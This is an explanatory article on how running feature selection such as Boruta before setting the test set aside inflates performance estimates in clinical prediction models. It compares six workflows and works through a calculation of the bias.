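# Feature selection before the test set is set aside: leakage and inflated performance in clinical prediction models

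## Clinical prediction models, held-out testing and feature selection with Boruta

A clinical prediction model uses a patient's measurements to estimate the probability that a disease is present or that some outcome will follow. In *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)*, Collins, Dhiman and colleagues (2024) count more than 300 such models for cardiovascular disease and more than 600 prognostic models for covid-19. They say very few reach routine practice, partly because so few are fairly evaluated. An evaluation can go wrong if data from the test patients were already used to choose the model's predictors.

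Galdino, de Sandes-Freitas and colleagues (2023) followed the usual plan in a study from Brazil, *Development and validation of a simple machine learning tool to predict mortality*. They wanted to predict which patients with leptospirosis, a bacterial infection spread through rat urine, would die in hospital. They had data on 295 patients, 32 of whom died, and 63 features. A feature is a measured variable that the model might use as a predictor, such as age, blood pressure or platelet count. After dropping six features with too many missing values, they assigned 235 patients to a training set and the other 60 to a test set. On the training set they ran Boruta, an algorithm that selects features with a detectable relation to the outcome, and it kept 14. They removed three more because of collinearity (overlap with other features), trained models on the remaining 11, and reported an AUC of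 0.776 on the test set for the better model. Studies in genetics or medical imaging follow the same plan but may start with thousands of features.

If Boruta had run on all 295 patients before the split, the test patients' outcomes would have helped pick the features. The test AUC would then, on average, overstate how well the model ranks new patients, even though the retraining used only the other 235.

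### What a test set estimates

A doctor applies a finished model to people whose outcomes nobody knows yet. The test set represents those people properly only if its outcomes had no influence on the model. *On Leakage in Machine Learning Pipelines* (Sasse, Nicolaisen-Sobesky and colleagues, 2023) gives the general rule that the result of a decision based on some data must be evaluated on other data that played no part in that decision. The rule covers decisions researchers make by eye as well as those made by an algorithm.

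The separation between training and test data is easy to break in small ways. Galdino and colleagues kept Boruta inside the training set, but they fitted two kinds of model and chose between them partly by their AUC in the test set, so the test set was not strictly held out. This probably made no difference, because the same model also had the higher AUC in the training set (0.772 against 0.738).

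The AUC, which medical statisticians also call the c statistic, is the standard performance measure in these studies. *Sample size requirements are not being considered in studies developing prediction models*, a 2023 review of 119 studies, found some version of it in 97% of them. The AUC is the probability that the model ranks a random patient with the outcome above a random patient without it. For example, a model might give probabilities of 0.70 and 0.30 to two patients who died, and 0.50, 0.20 and 0.10 to three who survived. There are 2 × 3 = 6 pairs of one death and one survivor. The patient at 0.70 ranks above all three survivors and the patient at 0.30 ranks above two of them, so five of the six pairs are in the right order and the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A tied pair would count as half. Chance gives an AUC of 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Because the AUC depends only on the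 order of the predictions, halving all five probabilities would leave it at 0.83, so a good AUC doesn't guarantee that the predicted risks match the observed ones.

When a test set has few patients, a single pair of patients can noticeably change the estimate. The accuracy figures that Galdino and colleagues report are consistent with a test set of seven deaths and 53 survivors, and the 95% confidence interval around their estimate of 0.776 runs from 0.601 to 0.951, which ranges from a nearly useless model to an excellent one. Collins and colleagues advise against random splits largely for this reason. Splitting a small dataset makes both parts too small, and in a very large one there is little overfitting for the split to detect. Even so, 54 of the 119 studies in the review split their data, using on average 69% of the patients for model development. This imprecision differs from leakage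 because a small test set can make the estimate too high or too low, whereas selecting features on the test patients mostly raises it.

What the test is there to detect is overfitting. A model overfits when it captures accidents of the patients used to build it, patterns that will not recur in anyone else. Collins and colleagues demonstrate the effect with data from CRASH-2, a trial with 20,207 trauma patients. They fitted models for death within 28 days on 14 features, ten of which were noise features, meaning features with no relation to the outcome in the population. A model built on everyone had an AUC of 0.815. When they built models on small samples and scored them on the very same patients, the AUC came out anywhere between 0.7 and just under 1, and on average well above 0.815. *Critical Appraisal and Data Extraction for Systematic Reviews of Prediction Modelling Studies*, the 2014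 paper behind a checklist called CHARMS, lists the conditions that make this optimism worse: a small dataset, many candidate features relative to the number of outcomes, selection of features from the data, and no shrinkage of the coefficients. The leptospirosis study met the first three, with about 25 deaths in the training set against 57 features and an algorithm choosing among them. (Its final model did use shrinkage.)

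Cross-validation avoids setting aside a fixed share of the patients for testing only. In k-fold cross-validation, the researcher divides the patients into k equal groups, or folds, usually five or ten. The researcher then builds a model on all folds but one, computes its AUC on the fold left out, and repeats this until every fold has been the test set once. With 295 patients and k = 5, each model is trained on 236 patients and tested on the other 59. The mean of the five AUCs is the estimate of performance.

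The researcher publishes a model from a final run on all 295 patients, not one of those five. The cross-validated AUC therefore measures the whole modelling procedure, from raw data to fitted model, including feature selection and tuning. To avoid inflating the AUC, each round has to repeat that whole procedure, as Collins and colleagues specify. If the procedure includes Boruta, it runs five times on five different training sets and may well return five different lists of features. Sasse and colleagues observe that practitioners sometimes skip this repetition because it takes computing time and leaves them with several lists to explain. If cross-validation also guides a choice, such as how many features to keep, avoiding an inflated estimate requires a second loop around the first, which is called nested cross-validation.

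### Filters, wrappers and embedded methods

Feature selection means using the data to choose which features go into the model. *An Introduction to Variable and Feature Selection* (Guyon and Elisseeff, 2003) divides the methods into filters, wrappers and embedded methods. Recent clinical guides, such as *Mastering CT-based radiomic research in lung cancer* (2025), use the same division.

A filter scores the features before any prediction model is trained. It might, for instance, keep the twenty features most correlated with the outcome. This is fast, and Guyon and Elisseeff consider it fairly robust against overfitting, but it can miss features that matter only in combination. For example, a disease might affect exactly those people who carry one of two markers but not both. If half the population carries each marker, independently of the other, each marker is equally common among the sick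 and the healthy. A filter would therefore discard both, although together they determine who has the disease.

A wrapper treats a learning algorithm as a black box and uses its predictive performance to score whole sets of features. Backward elimination, for example, starts with all the features and repeatedly drops the one whose removal reduces performance the least. Some shortcut like this is needed because 57 features have about 1.4 × 10¹⁷ possible subsets, too many to score one by one.

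An embedded method selects features during training. The lasso, for example, is a regression with a penalty on the size of its coefficients. The penalty sets many of them to exactly zero, which removes those features from the model.

Researchers also combine feature selection methods. *Machine learning early risk assessment model for acute kidney injury* (2026) studied 3,799 critically ill children. The lasso selected 19 features and Boruta selected 24, and the final model used the 14 that both selected.

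A filter that selects features by their correlation with the outcome uses the test patients' outcomes if it is run on their data, just as a wrapper would. This is easier to overlook with a filter than with the other methods, because filtering resembles routine data cleaning and happens before any modelling.

### Ranking by importance and retraining

Many clinical papers select features less formally, by fitting a model on all the features, ranking them by their importance in that model, and training again on the highest-ranked ones.

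Two measures of feature importance are common. Permutation importance is the accuracy a model loses when the values of one feature are shuffled across patients. If shuffling blood pressure does not reduce accuracy, the model was not using it. SHAP values, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), are calculated for individual predictions. If the average predicted risk is 11% and one patient's is 30%, the SHAP values divide the 19-point difference among that patient's features, using a result from game theory that gives a unique way to divide it. The mean absolute SHAP value of a feature across patients determines its rank.

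Neither measure determines how many features to keep, and practice varies. *Early Type 2 diabetes risk prediction using explainable machine learning* (2026) retrained every model on the top ten features. *A machine learning-based model for assessing community-acquired pneumonia severity* (2026) went from 24 features down to one, trained a new model at each size, and kept the smallest set whose AUC was not significantly below that of the full model. Under that rule, a smaller study will tend to keep fewer features because it has less power to detect a drop in AUC. *An interpretable machine learning model for predicting the risk of in-hospital death* (2026), a study of brain injury, removed features three at a time, from 17 to 11, and judged each step by 10-fold cross-validation within the training set. The researchers state that they did not access the test set at any point in the pruning.

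That statement is worth looking for in any paper of this kind. If the first model trained on all the patients, its ranking already reflects the test patients' outcomes, even if the second model trained only on the training patients.

### How Boruta works

Kursa and Rudnicki (2010) presented Boruta in *Feature Selection with the Boruta Package*. They built it to solve what they call the all-relevant problem, which is to find every feature that carries information about the outcome, including features that duplicate one another. Most selection methods look for the smallest set of features that predicts well. If two blood tests measure nearly the same thing and both relate to the outcome, Boruta should keep both, whereas a smallest-set method keeps only one.

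Boruta relies on a random forest, a collection of several hundred decision trees that classify a patient by vote, each grown on a random resample of the patients. The forest gives every feature a permutation importance score. Even a worthless feature rarely scores exactly zero, and no standard statistical table shows how high a score must be to count as more than noise. Kursa and Rudnicki therefore created features known to be worthless and measured how high they scored.

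1. Copy every feature and shuffle the values of each copy across patients. The result is a shadow feature: it has the same values as the original but no link to the outcome. There are always at least five shadows, even when there are fewer features.
2. Train a random forest on the real and the shadow features together.
3. Compute a Z score for each feature, real or shadow: the average loss of accuracy when its values are shuffled, divided by the standard deviation of that loss across the trees.
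4. Find the highest Z score among the shadows. Every real feature that exceeds it scores a hit.
5. For each feature still undecided, test whether its hits so far are significantly more, or significantly fewer, than chance would give.
6. Confirm the features with significantly more hits. Reject those with significantly fewer and remove them for good.
7. Throw the shadows away, make new ones and repeat, until every feature has a verdict or the runs reach a preset limit. Features without a verdict at that point are tentative.

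The test in step 5 is binomial. Its null hypothesis is that a feature has an even chance of beating the best shadow in each run. With many features, some will do so repeatedly by chance, so the current software applies a Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of features. With 57 features and the default level of 0.01, the threshold is 0.01/57, or 1 in 5,700. Thirteen hits in thirteen runs meet it, with a probability of 1 in 8,192 under the null hypothesis, but twelve in twelve (1 in 4,096) do not. With 5,000 features, it would take nineteen straight hits.

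The steps in the 2010 paper do not include the correction. According to the current manual, *Package {Boruta}* (Kursa and Rudnicki, 2026), versions 1.x and 2.x effectively ran without it, so the same data could yield a longer list under an old version than under a new one. The 2010 version also began with three start-up rounds, in which it compared features with the fifth, third and second best shadow in turn and could reject features but not confirm them.

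Kursa and Rudnicki illustrate the procedure on a dataset of ozone levels with 12 features. After 48 forests, Boruta had confirmed nine features and rejected three. One confirmed feature had scored higher than the best shadow in 44 of the 48 runs, and one rejected feature had done so in six. When they stopped the process early, that rejected feature and one of the nine were still tentative. More runs usually settle such cases. The package can also decide them by comparing a feature's median score with the median of the best shadow, but the manual describes this as a much weaker test, to use only when a strict decision is highly desired.

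The repeated runs account for randomness in the shuffling and the forest, but not for chance patterns in the sample, because every run uses the same patients. The shadow test therefore does not protect a later test AUC from bias.

Feature selection can make a model look more accurate than it is, so when Kursa and Rudnicki measured Boruta's effect on accuracy in the original Boruta paper, they correctly set the test data aside before selecting features. They cite a 2002 demonstration by Ambroise and McLachlan that a classifier built from uninformative features can be 100% accurate on its training data and no better than guessing on a test set. They used Madelon, an artificial dataset with 2,000 cases and 500 features, of which 20 carry information. Ten times, they split off 10% of the cases, ran Boruta on the other 90%, trained a random forest on the selected features and tested it on the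 10%. The average error fell from about 29% with all the features to about 10% with the selected ones.

In the same experiment, Boruta's practical advantage was that it determined how many features to keep. A forest trained on the top features of one ordinary importance ranking did almost exactly as well, at about 11% error, but Kursa and Rudnicki used the number of features Boruta had selected as the cutoff for that ranking.

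### Why clinical researchers use it

A ranking leaves the researcher to choose a cutoff, such as the top ten or top fifteen features, and justify it to reviewers. Boruta instead classifies each feature as confirmed, rejected or tentative. The manual advises users to keep the default significance level and to raise the maximum number of runs only to resolve tentative features.

The other attraction is a short list of features, since a nurse has to measure or a laboratory has to process every feature in a bedside model. Casiraghi, Malchiodi and colleagues (2020), in *Explainable Machine Learning for Early Assessment of COVID-19 Risk Prediction*, combined Boruta with random forests on data from 300 emergency patients to find the most relevant variables and reduce them to simple decision rules for clinicians. *Machine learning-based early screening of mild cognitive impairment* (2025) used Boruta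 to narrow down 52 candidate variables, citing concern about overfitting. *Radiomics-based risk prediction* (2026), which works with numerical features computed from medical images, cites the algorithm's transparency and ability to handle high-dimensional data.

When Boruta produces a short list, however, that is largely a by-product, because an all-relevant method keeps redundant features on purpose. Kursa and Rudnicki point users who want a compact, uncorrelated set to other packages for further pruning. This explains why Galdino and colleagues still had to remove three collinear features after Boruta, and perhaps why the kidney study also used the lasso. Each extra pruning step uses the data to choose features, so it must also be kept separate from the test patients.

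### Feature selection as a form of leakage

Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, define leakage as a spurious relationship between the features and the outcome that arises from how researchers collected, sampled or pre-processed the data. Leakage usually makes performance look better than it is, because the relationship is absent from the population that the claim is about. They distinguish eight types in three groups. In the first group, researchers fail to separate training from test data: they have no test set, pre-process both parts together (for instance, by filling in missing values from the pooled data), select features on both parts together, or leave duplicate records that end up in both parts. The second group has one type, in which the model includes features it should not have, such as the use of drugs against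 hypertension in a model for hypertension. In the third group, the test set does not represent the population of interest because it predates the training data, shares patients or other dependencies with them, or comes from skewed sampling. They gathered 22 reviews from 17 fields that had found leakage, affecting 294 papers in total, and they regard that count as a lower bound.

With Boruta, feature-selection leakage means using test patients' outcomes to choose the features of the model later tested on them. Sasse and colleagues describe a paper that reported 91% accuracy in predicting suicidality in young people from brain scans and was retracted because its features were selected this way. A leaky workflow includes the test patients in feature selection, while a clean one runs the same analysis but leaves them out of that step. Inflation is the leaky estimate of performance minus the clean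 one.

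## Which order of selecting and splitting biases which figure

A paper on a prediction model usually reports more than one performance figure, and the same selection step can bias one but not another. A reader can judge a figure by checking whether the outcomes of the patients used to calculate it had already influenced the model. The six workflows below differ on this point. The examples use the numbers from the leptospirosis study, with 295 patients split into 235 for training and 60 for testing.

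### 1. Select on all patients, split, retrain, test

The researcher runs Boruta on all 295 patients, splits them into 235 for training and 60 for testing, trains a model on the 235 with the confirmed features, and reports its AUC on the 60. This is feature-selection leakage, so the test AUC is too high on average. McLachlan, Chevelu and Zhu (2008), in *Correcting for selection bias via cross-validation in the classification of microarray data*, call this a common mistake in gene-expression studies that often leads to claims of almost zero error from only a few genes. Cross-validation within the 235 would also be unsound, because Boruta used their outcomes too.

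This workflow is biased despite the split and the retraining, because retraining changes the coefficients but keeps the list of features, which Boruta selected using all 295 patients. Suppose that a noise feature happens to be higher among the 32 patients who died. Boruta may confirm it because the pattern holds across all 295, so it probably holds in both the 235 used for retraining and the 60 used for testing. The retrained model learns the pattern from the 235, and testing on the 60 then appears to confirm it. McLachlan and colleagues add that if only the selected genes are available, nobody can correct the bias afterwards, because a correction has to repeat the selection from the full set.

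Repeating the random split doesn't remove the bias, because every new test set still consists of patients whose data were used to select the features. Averaging over 100 splits evens out the chance variation between them, but the average is still inflated, and the small spread around it can be falsely reassuring. Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Model validation in machine learning*, make the same point about splits that put one person's recordings in both the training and test sets, where repetition reduces the variation around an invalid target. Changing the size of the test set doesn't remove the bias either. In *Application of high-dimensional feature selection*, which predicted height, body mass index and HDL cholesterol from genetic data, the share of people held out made no substantial difference to the bias when features had been selected on the whole dataset.

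Bootstrapping Boruta on all 295 patients still lets the test patients influence feature selection. The researcher draws 100 samples with replacement, runs Boruta on each and keeps the features it confirms in, for example, at least 80. This removes features that depend on a handful of patients, but each test patient appears in about 63% of the samples, and a chance pattern in the 295 will tend to recur in samples drawn from them. The procedure measures how stable the selection is within this dataset, not whether the features would predict in new patients. Bootstrapping only the 235 training patients would keep the test AUC unbiased.

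### 2. Select on all patients, then cross-validate the classifier

Here the researcher runs Boruta once on all 295 patients and then cross-validates only the classifier, with the same features in every round. Sauer, Boulesteix and colleagues (2025) call this "incomplete resampling" in *Beyond algorithm hyperparameters*. They suspect that some users see it as a way to save time.

Selecting features on all patients before cross-validation biases the performance estimate from every fold, as it does with a single split, because the test patients took part in the selection. Averaging across the folds cannot remove this bias.

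The difference from a clean cross-validation is small on paper. Write D for all the patients, D₋ₖ for the patients outside fold k, and S(·) for the features that the selection returns when run on a given set of patients. In round k:

- the clean version trains on D₋ₖ with the features S(D₋ₖ);
- the leaky version trains on D₋ₖ with the features S(D).

Both versions then test on fold k. McLachlan and colleagues write the two error rates this way and call the clean version external cross-validation and the leaky version internal cross-validation. The name "external" is confusing because external validation means testing a model in a different population or setting. In their breast cancer example with eight genes, the leaky error rate was 15% and the clean one was 29%. *Molecular signatures from omics data* warns that the leaky version can produce error rates of zero even when the case and control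 labels are random.

The final model from a leaky workflow may still be reasonable. After a clean cross-validation, the final run also uses all patients, as in the Boruta pipeline of *An open-source, configurable machine learning pipeline for predicting blood culture outcomes*. With the same settings, both workflows produce the same final model, and only the AUC reported for the leaky one is wrong.

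### 3. Select on the training set, cross-validate inside it, then test once

In this workflow the researcher first sets the 60 test patients aside, then runs Boruta once on the other 235. The researcher cross-validates on the 235 with that feature list fixed, perhaps to tune the model or to choose between algorithms. The researcher then trains the chosen version on all 235 and tests it once on the 60.

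The cross-validated AUC is too high for the same reason as in incomplete resampling. With five folds, each round tests on 47 patients whose outcomes helped choose the features. The test AUC is sound because the outcomes of the 60 test patients did not influence feature selection or model fitting.

In this workflow, the test result is sound, but the cross-validated AUC is not a clean estimate. Boruta used all 235 training patients, including the 47 held out in each round of cross-validation, when only the other 188 should count as training data. An author may present the cross-validated AUC as clean because feature selection "used only the training data", which is true only of the main split. A reviewer who has learned that selection belongs inside the cross-validation may wrongly reject the test result as well.

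If such a paper reports a cross-validated AUC of 0.88 and a test AUC of 0.76, the selection step alone might explain the gap, so the gap does not show that the test patients were unusual. Readers should take 0.76 as the estimate of performance.

Fixing the features does more serious harm to the tuning, because it raises some candidates' scores more than others and can therefore change which one ranks first. *Not All Data Leakage Is Equal* (Sharma, 2026) measured the same mechanism, selecting features on all the data before a split, and found that it added about 2.5 points of AUC (on a scale of 100) for logistic regression and nearest-neighbour models but only 0.7 for random forests. A researcher comparing these algorithms on a fixed feature list would thus tend to favour logistic regression without good reason.

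Leakage can also bias the choice of how many features to keep. In the breast cancer data of McLachlan and colleagues, the leaky cross-validation put the lowest error, 10%, at 64 genes. When they repeated the selection in each fold, the error at 64 genes was 33% and the lowest was 29%, at both 8 and 256 genes. With only 78 patients, the difference between 33% and 29% is about three people, which does not prove that 64 was a worse choice. But the clean estimates did not support the leaky cross-validation's apparently clear preference for one size.

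Selecting features on all the data before cross-validation probably also leads researchers to choose too weak a penalty when they tune its strength. A noise feature that passed the selection tends to correlate with the outcome in the left-out fold as well as in the training folds, so settings that rely heavily on it score well.

A badly tuned model predicts less well in new patients, and the test AUC will show this. *Non-linear dynamical signal characterization for prediction of defibrillation success through machine learning* calls the drop a "negative bias" in test accuracy and adds another layer of cross-validation to avoid it. "Bias" is misleading because the test is measuring a real loss. The size of the loss varies, but *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation* (Cawley and Talbot, 2010) found that overfitting the criterion used to choose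 a model can degrade performance to a surprising degree. If the researcher does not use cross-validation to tune or choose anything, the only harm is a figure that should not be reported as performance.

### 4. Rank features on the test patients, retrain, test on them again

The researcher splits first and trains a model on the 235 training patients with all 57 features. The researcher then computes feature importance on the 60 test patients, keeps the top ten features, retrains on the 235 and tests on the same 60. Using the test patients to choose the features biases the final test result. The step may look harmless because computing importance on held-out patients is a sensible way to interpret a finished model, if the model is then left unchanged.

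Permutation importance uses the test outcomes directly because it measures a loss of accuracy on the test patients. A noise feature ranks high if the pattern the model learned for it in the 235 training patients recurs by chance in the 60 test patients. The retrained model is likely to learn the same pattern, which again improves its predictions for those 60. Its test AUC is therefore too high, but the first model's AUC, calculated before the ranking, is sound.

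Unlike permutation importance, SHAP values are calculated from the patient's measurements without the outcome, except in variants that explain the model's error instead of its prediction. Agreement with the outcomes of the 60 patients therefore cannot raise a feature's SHAP ranking. A feature can still rank higher because it happens to vary a lot among these patients, so the second test AUC is no longer guaranteed to be unbiased, but there is no reason to expect as much inflation as with permutation importance. That changes if the researcher also uses the test AUC to decide how many of the ranked features to keep.

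### 5. Select correctly, but report the best of several test scores

A researcher who keeps every selection step within the training set of 235 can still end up using the test outcomes to choose the feature list. This happens if the researcher builds several versions of the model, for instance with Boruta, with the lasso and with the top ten or twenty features of a ranking, then tests each version on the test set of 60 and reports the best.

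By a rough calculation, choosing the best of ten model versions by test AUC could raise the reported AUC from 0.75 to about 0.81 on average. The confidence interval in the leptospirosis study implies a standard error of about 0.09 for an AUC from 60 patients. Suppose all ten versions have a true AUC of 0.75, and their test AUCs have a correlation of 0.8 because they come from the same patients. The part of the error that differs between versions then has a standard deviation of 0.09 × √0.2, or about 0.04. The highest of ten normal values lies on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, which adds about 0.06 to the AUC.

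*Very Important Pool (VIP) genes* describes this bias as less severe than the bias from selecting on all samples. That is plausible when choosing among a few finished lists, but the bias grows with the number of versions. *Applications of Machine Learning in Human Microbiome Studies* calls it the winner's curse and gives the example of an analyst who tries 1,000 combinations of methods. It says that in small or imbalanced datasets, an AUC of 0.7 is not uncommon when the true value is 0.5.

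The winner's curse also affects cross-validation, even when features are selected inside every fold. McLachlan and colleagues estimated an error rate of 29% this way for eight genes, but they had chosen eight because it gave one of the lowest rates. When they included the choice of how many genes to use in the cross-validation, the estimate rose to 37%.

Researchers can tune on the test set without a formal search. Sauer and colleagues point out that a researcher does this by handling missing values differently after a disappointing test AUC and testing again. Sasse and colleagues mention a machine learning competition that disqualified a team for evaluating on the test set many times.

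Researchers disagree about whether to call this leakage. Apicella, Isgrò and Prevete (2024), in *Don't Push the Button!*, treat it as a multiple-comparisons problem rather than leakage proper, because no information passes from the test data into training. Sasse and colleagues do count such choices as leakage, arguing that any data used for a decision are in effect training data. Either way, the reported AUC is too high. A version's test score remains sound if the researcher named that version as the main one before looking at any results.

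### 6. Select on the training patients, fix everything, test once

The researcher sets 60 patients aside, uses the remaining 235 to run Boruta and make every other choice, and only then computes the test AUC. No information from the 60 test patients influences the model, so the test AUC is an unbiased estimate of this particular model's performance, though an imprecise one with so few patients.

"Everything" includes the feature list, the coefficients, the values used to fill in missing measurements and any threshold above which a patient counts as high-risk. *Molecular signatures from omics data* calls a model "locked down" when the exact computation that turns a new sample into a prediction no longer changes. A poor test result has to stand, because revising the model and testing it again would turn the test set into a tuning set.

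After testing, some researchers rerun the whole procedure on all 295 patients, so as not to waste data, and publish the resulting model instead of the tested one. Sauer and colleagues call this a temporary hold-out, as opposed to a permanent one. The test AUC then comes from a model built on fewer patients and will, if anything, be slightly too low for the published model.

### Steps that do not use the outcome

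Boruta compares features with the outcome, but other preparation steps ignore it. Examples are scaling each feature to the same variance, replacing missing values with the median and discarding features that barely vary. Many researchers apply these steps to the whole dataset before splitting it. Moscovich and Rosset (2019) show in *On the cross-validation bias due to unsupervised preprocessing* that this can bias the resulting performance estimate in either direction. They quote a leading textbook that allows it for variance filters, on the grounds that a filter that ignores the outcome gives the features no unfair advantage.

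One of Moscovich and Rosset's examples concerns rare categories. Suppose there are 20 equally common diagnosis codes, and the researcher merges every code with fewer than two patients into a "rare" group that always gets the same average prediction. The researcher counts codes across 20 training patients and one held-out patient. Because the held-out patient is included in the count, their code needs only one other patient to stay out of the rare group, whereas a truly new patient's code needs two. By their formulas, the held-out patient has a 36% chance of being in the rare group and the new patient has a 72% chance. In their simplest case, where the code determines the outcome exactly, the estimated error is therefore half the true error.

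Their variance filter produced the opposite bias. Keeping the features with the highest variance across all patients tends to select those on which the held-out patients have extreme values. An error in a coefficient changes the prediction more when the feature's value is extreme, so the model looked worse in validation than it was. In some simulations it appeared to predict worse than a model that used none of the features, although it actually predicted better.

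In all the paper's realistic examples, the bias disappears as the number of patients grows and the number of features stays fixed. If the number of features grows while the number of patients stays fixed, the bias from the variance filter grows without limit. Gene-expression and imaging studies are closer to the second case.

Measurements on real data mostly suggest small effects. Sharma found that scaling and median imputation before the split changed the AUC by about a tenth of a point or less, on average, across eight mostly low-dimensional datasets. Datta and Miranda Soberanis (2026), in *Quantifying Methodological Inflation in Clinical Machine Learning*, compared filters on 59 blood samples from a Parkinson's disease study. Choosing 50 gene probes by their relation to the diagnosis on all samples raised the AUC from 0.71 to nearly 1, while choosing them by variance on all samples did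 not raise it. The variance result is weak evidence, because that model performed at chance in both versions, and with 1,000 probes the penalty had shrunk all its coefficients to zero, so it could hardly have shown any inflation. An earlier study by Hornung, Bernau and colleagues, *A measure of the impact of CV incompleteness on prediction error estimation*, found that reducing the features to principal components on the whole dataset made the error estimates too optimistic, but that a standard normalisation did not substantially do so.

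For a study with a few dozen features and several hundred patients, scaling before the split is a minor fault, much less serious than running Boruta before it. The safe order is to estimate the means, medians and variances on the training patients and then apply them unchanged to the test patients. Estimating them again on the test patients is also a mistake. Sasse and colleagues note that this makes one test patient's prediction depend on the others, and that it fails when the model is used on a single new patient, whose value minus its own mean is always zero. Steps that estimate nothing from other patients, such as taking a logarithm or adding two scores, can safely come before the split, as long as they also come before any step that does estimate something from other patients.

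### The six workflows compared

| Workflow | What crosses over | Biased figure | Sound figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Select on all patients, split, retrain, test | Test patients' outcomes, through the feature list | Test AUC (too high) | None |
| 2. Select on all patients, cross-validate the classifier | Outcomes of each fold's test patients, through the feature list | AUC in every fold, and the mean (too high) | None |
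| 3. Split, select on the training set, cross-validate inside it with fixed features, test once | Outcomes of each left-out fold, within the training set only | Cross-validated AUC (too high, and may misguide tuning) | Test AUC |
| 4. Split, train, rank features on the test patients, retrain, test again | Test outcomes with permutation importance; only test measurements with ordinary SHAP | Second test AUC (too high with permutation importance; either direction with SHAP) | Test AUC of the first model |
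| 5. Split, select correctly, report the best of several test scores | Test outcomes, through the choice of version | Best test AUC (too high) | Test AUC of a version named in advance |
| 6. Split, select on the training set, fix everything, test once | Nothing | None | Test AUC |

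## Why selecting on test patients raises the score: a calculation

This calculation shows how large the bias should be when a researcher selects features on all patients, then splits the patients into training and test sets, retrains the model and tests it. The calculation is not from a published source. It covers the simplest case, where every feature is noise, so the true AUC is 0.50 and anything above that is inflation. It assumes that the features are independent of one another and normally distributed with a variance of 1, and that half the patients have the outcome.

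### The chance difference in a noise feature

The difference d is the mean of a noise feature among the n/2 patients with the outcome minus its mean among the n/2 patients without it. In the population this difference is zero. In a sample, each mean has a variance of 2/n, so d has a variance of 4/n. With 200 patients, the variance of d is 0.02 and its standard deviation is about 0.14. Dividing d by its standard deviation gives z, which follows the standard normal distribution.

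The researcher keeps the features with the largest differences between the classes, in either direction. The patients are then split at random, with both classes equally represented in each part. On average, a random part of the sample has the same difference as the whole, so a noise feature that differs by 0.41 across all 200 patients has an expected difference of 0.41 among the test patients. The expected difference would be zero among new patients, or among the test patients if the researcher had selected features on the training patients alone.

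### Example A: 200 patients and 1,000 noise features

The researcher keeps the ten features with the largest differences across all 200 patients, trains on 140 and tests on 60. The model is a weighted sum of the ten features, and each weight is proportional to the feature's difference in the training patients. (With independent features, logistic regression does nearly the same.)

1. The ten features are the top 1%, which means that z is above 2.58 or below −2.58. The mean of z² in those tails is 1 + 2.576 × 2.892, or about 8.45, compared with 1 for all noise features. (The 2.892 is the mean size of z in the tails.)
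2. Each squared difference is z² × 4/n, so the ten add up to about 10 × 8.45 × 0.02 = 1.69.
3. Call a feature's difference a in the training patients and b in the test patients. The gap between the two classes' mean scores in the test set is the sum of a × b over the ten features. If a and b both equalled d, the gap would be 1.69.
4. They do not quite equal d, because d = 0.7a + 0.3b. Once d is fixed, a training difference above d forces a test difference below it. This offset lowers the expected value of a × b by 4/n, or 0.02 per feature, which leaves a gap of 1.49.
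5. Within each class, the variance of the score is the sum of a². The scatter of a around d adds 0.02 × 0.3/0.7 per feature, so the sum is about 1.78 and the standard deviation is 1.33.
6. The classes are therefore 1.49/1.33 = 1.12 standard deviations apart. For two normal distributions with equal spread, the AUC is Φ(1.12/√2), where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. This gives 0.79.

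With 30 patients in each class, the test AUC of a useless model has a standard error of about 0.075, so an AUC of 0.79 is nearly four standard errors above chance and could easily be mistaken for a real finding. Maindonald and Burden (2005), in *Selection bias in plots of microarray or other data*, showed the same effect in a plot made from random numbers. They kept the nine best of 4,190 features for 24 samples, and the plotted scores formed clearly separate groups. The separation vanished when they reselected the features in every fold and plotted only the held-out samples.

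The same steps give a general formula. If k is the number of features kept, M is their mean z², and r is the ratio of test to training patients, then

separation = √(4k/n) × (M − 1) / √(M + r)

and the AUC is Φ(separation/√2). When the researcher keeps every feature, M is 1 and the separation is zero. The bias therefore comes entirely from the selection, and training on 140 of the patients and testing on the other 60 adds none.

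### Example B: 2,000 patients and 30 noise features

Many clinical datasets have far more patients than features. Suppose the researcher has 2,000 patients and 30 noise features, and again keeps ten features and splits the data 70/30. The ten kept features, the top third, have z beyond ±0.97 and a mean z² of only 2.45. The variance of a difference falls to 0.002, so the squared differences add up to 0.049. The offset reduces the gap to 0.029. The standard deviation of the score is 0.24, so the separation is 0.12 and the test AUC is about 0.53.

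A useful model would also contain real predictors. If we add one real feature that always passes selection and has an AUC of 0.76 by itself (class means one standard deviation apart), the leaky workflow gives an expected AUC of 0.760 and the clean one 0.753, an inflation of less than 0.01. The clean figure is slightly below 0.76 because the ten noise features add random variation to the score. They do this in the leaky workflow too, but there the chance differences in the test patients offset the loss.

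Example B resembles the typical dataset in Roth's *Which Leakage Types Matter?* (2026), where the datasets have a median of 1,901 rows and 18 features. Roth found that feature-selection leakage had a negligible effect at typical dimensions but raised AUC by an average of 0.018 in datasets with more than one feature for every ten rows.

### What drives the bias

The table shows the test AUC that the formula gives when one input of example A is changed at a time. The true AUC is 0.50 in every row.

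| Change to example A | Expected leaky test AUC |
|---|---|
| None (200 patients, 1,000 candidates, 10 kept) | 0.79 |
| 100 candidates | 0.69 |
| 10,000 candidates | 0.85 |
| 100 patients | 0.87 |
| 2,000 patients | 0.60 |
| 100 features kept | 0.94 |
| 500 features kept | 0.90 |
| All 1,000 features kept | 0.50 |
| Half the patients used for training | 0.78 |

The largest chance differences grow with the number of candidate features, but only slowly, because the maximum of many normal values grows slowly. The relevant number is every feature searched, including any that the researcher discarded earlier after looking at their relation to the outcome. If a paper reports "30 candidate predictors", the researcher may have started with 1,000.

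The separation shrinks as the square root of the number of patients grows, so a large study reduces the bias but doesn't remove it. With 1,000 candidate features, the AUC is still 0.60 at 2,000 patients. Sharma's benchmark added at least 150 noise features to each dataset. The inflation was largest, at about 0.05, in two of the three smallest datasets, which had 150 and 250 rows.

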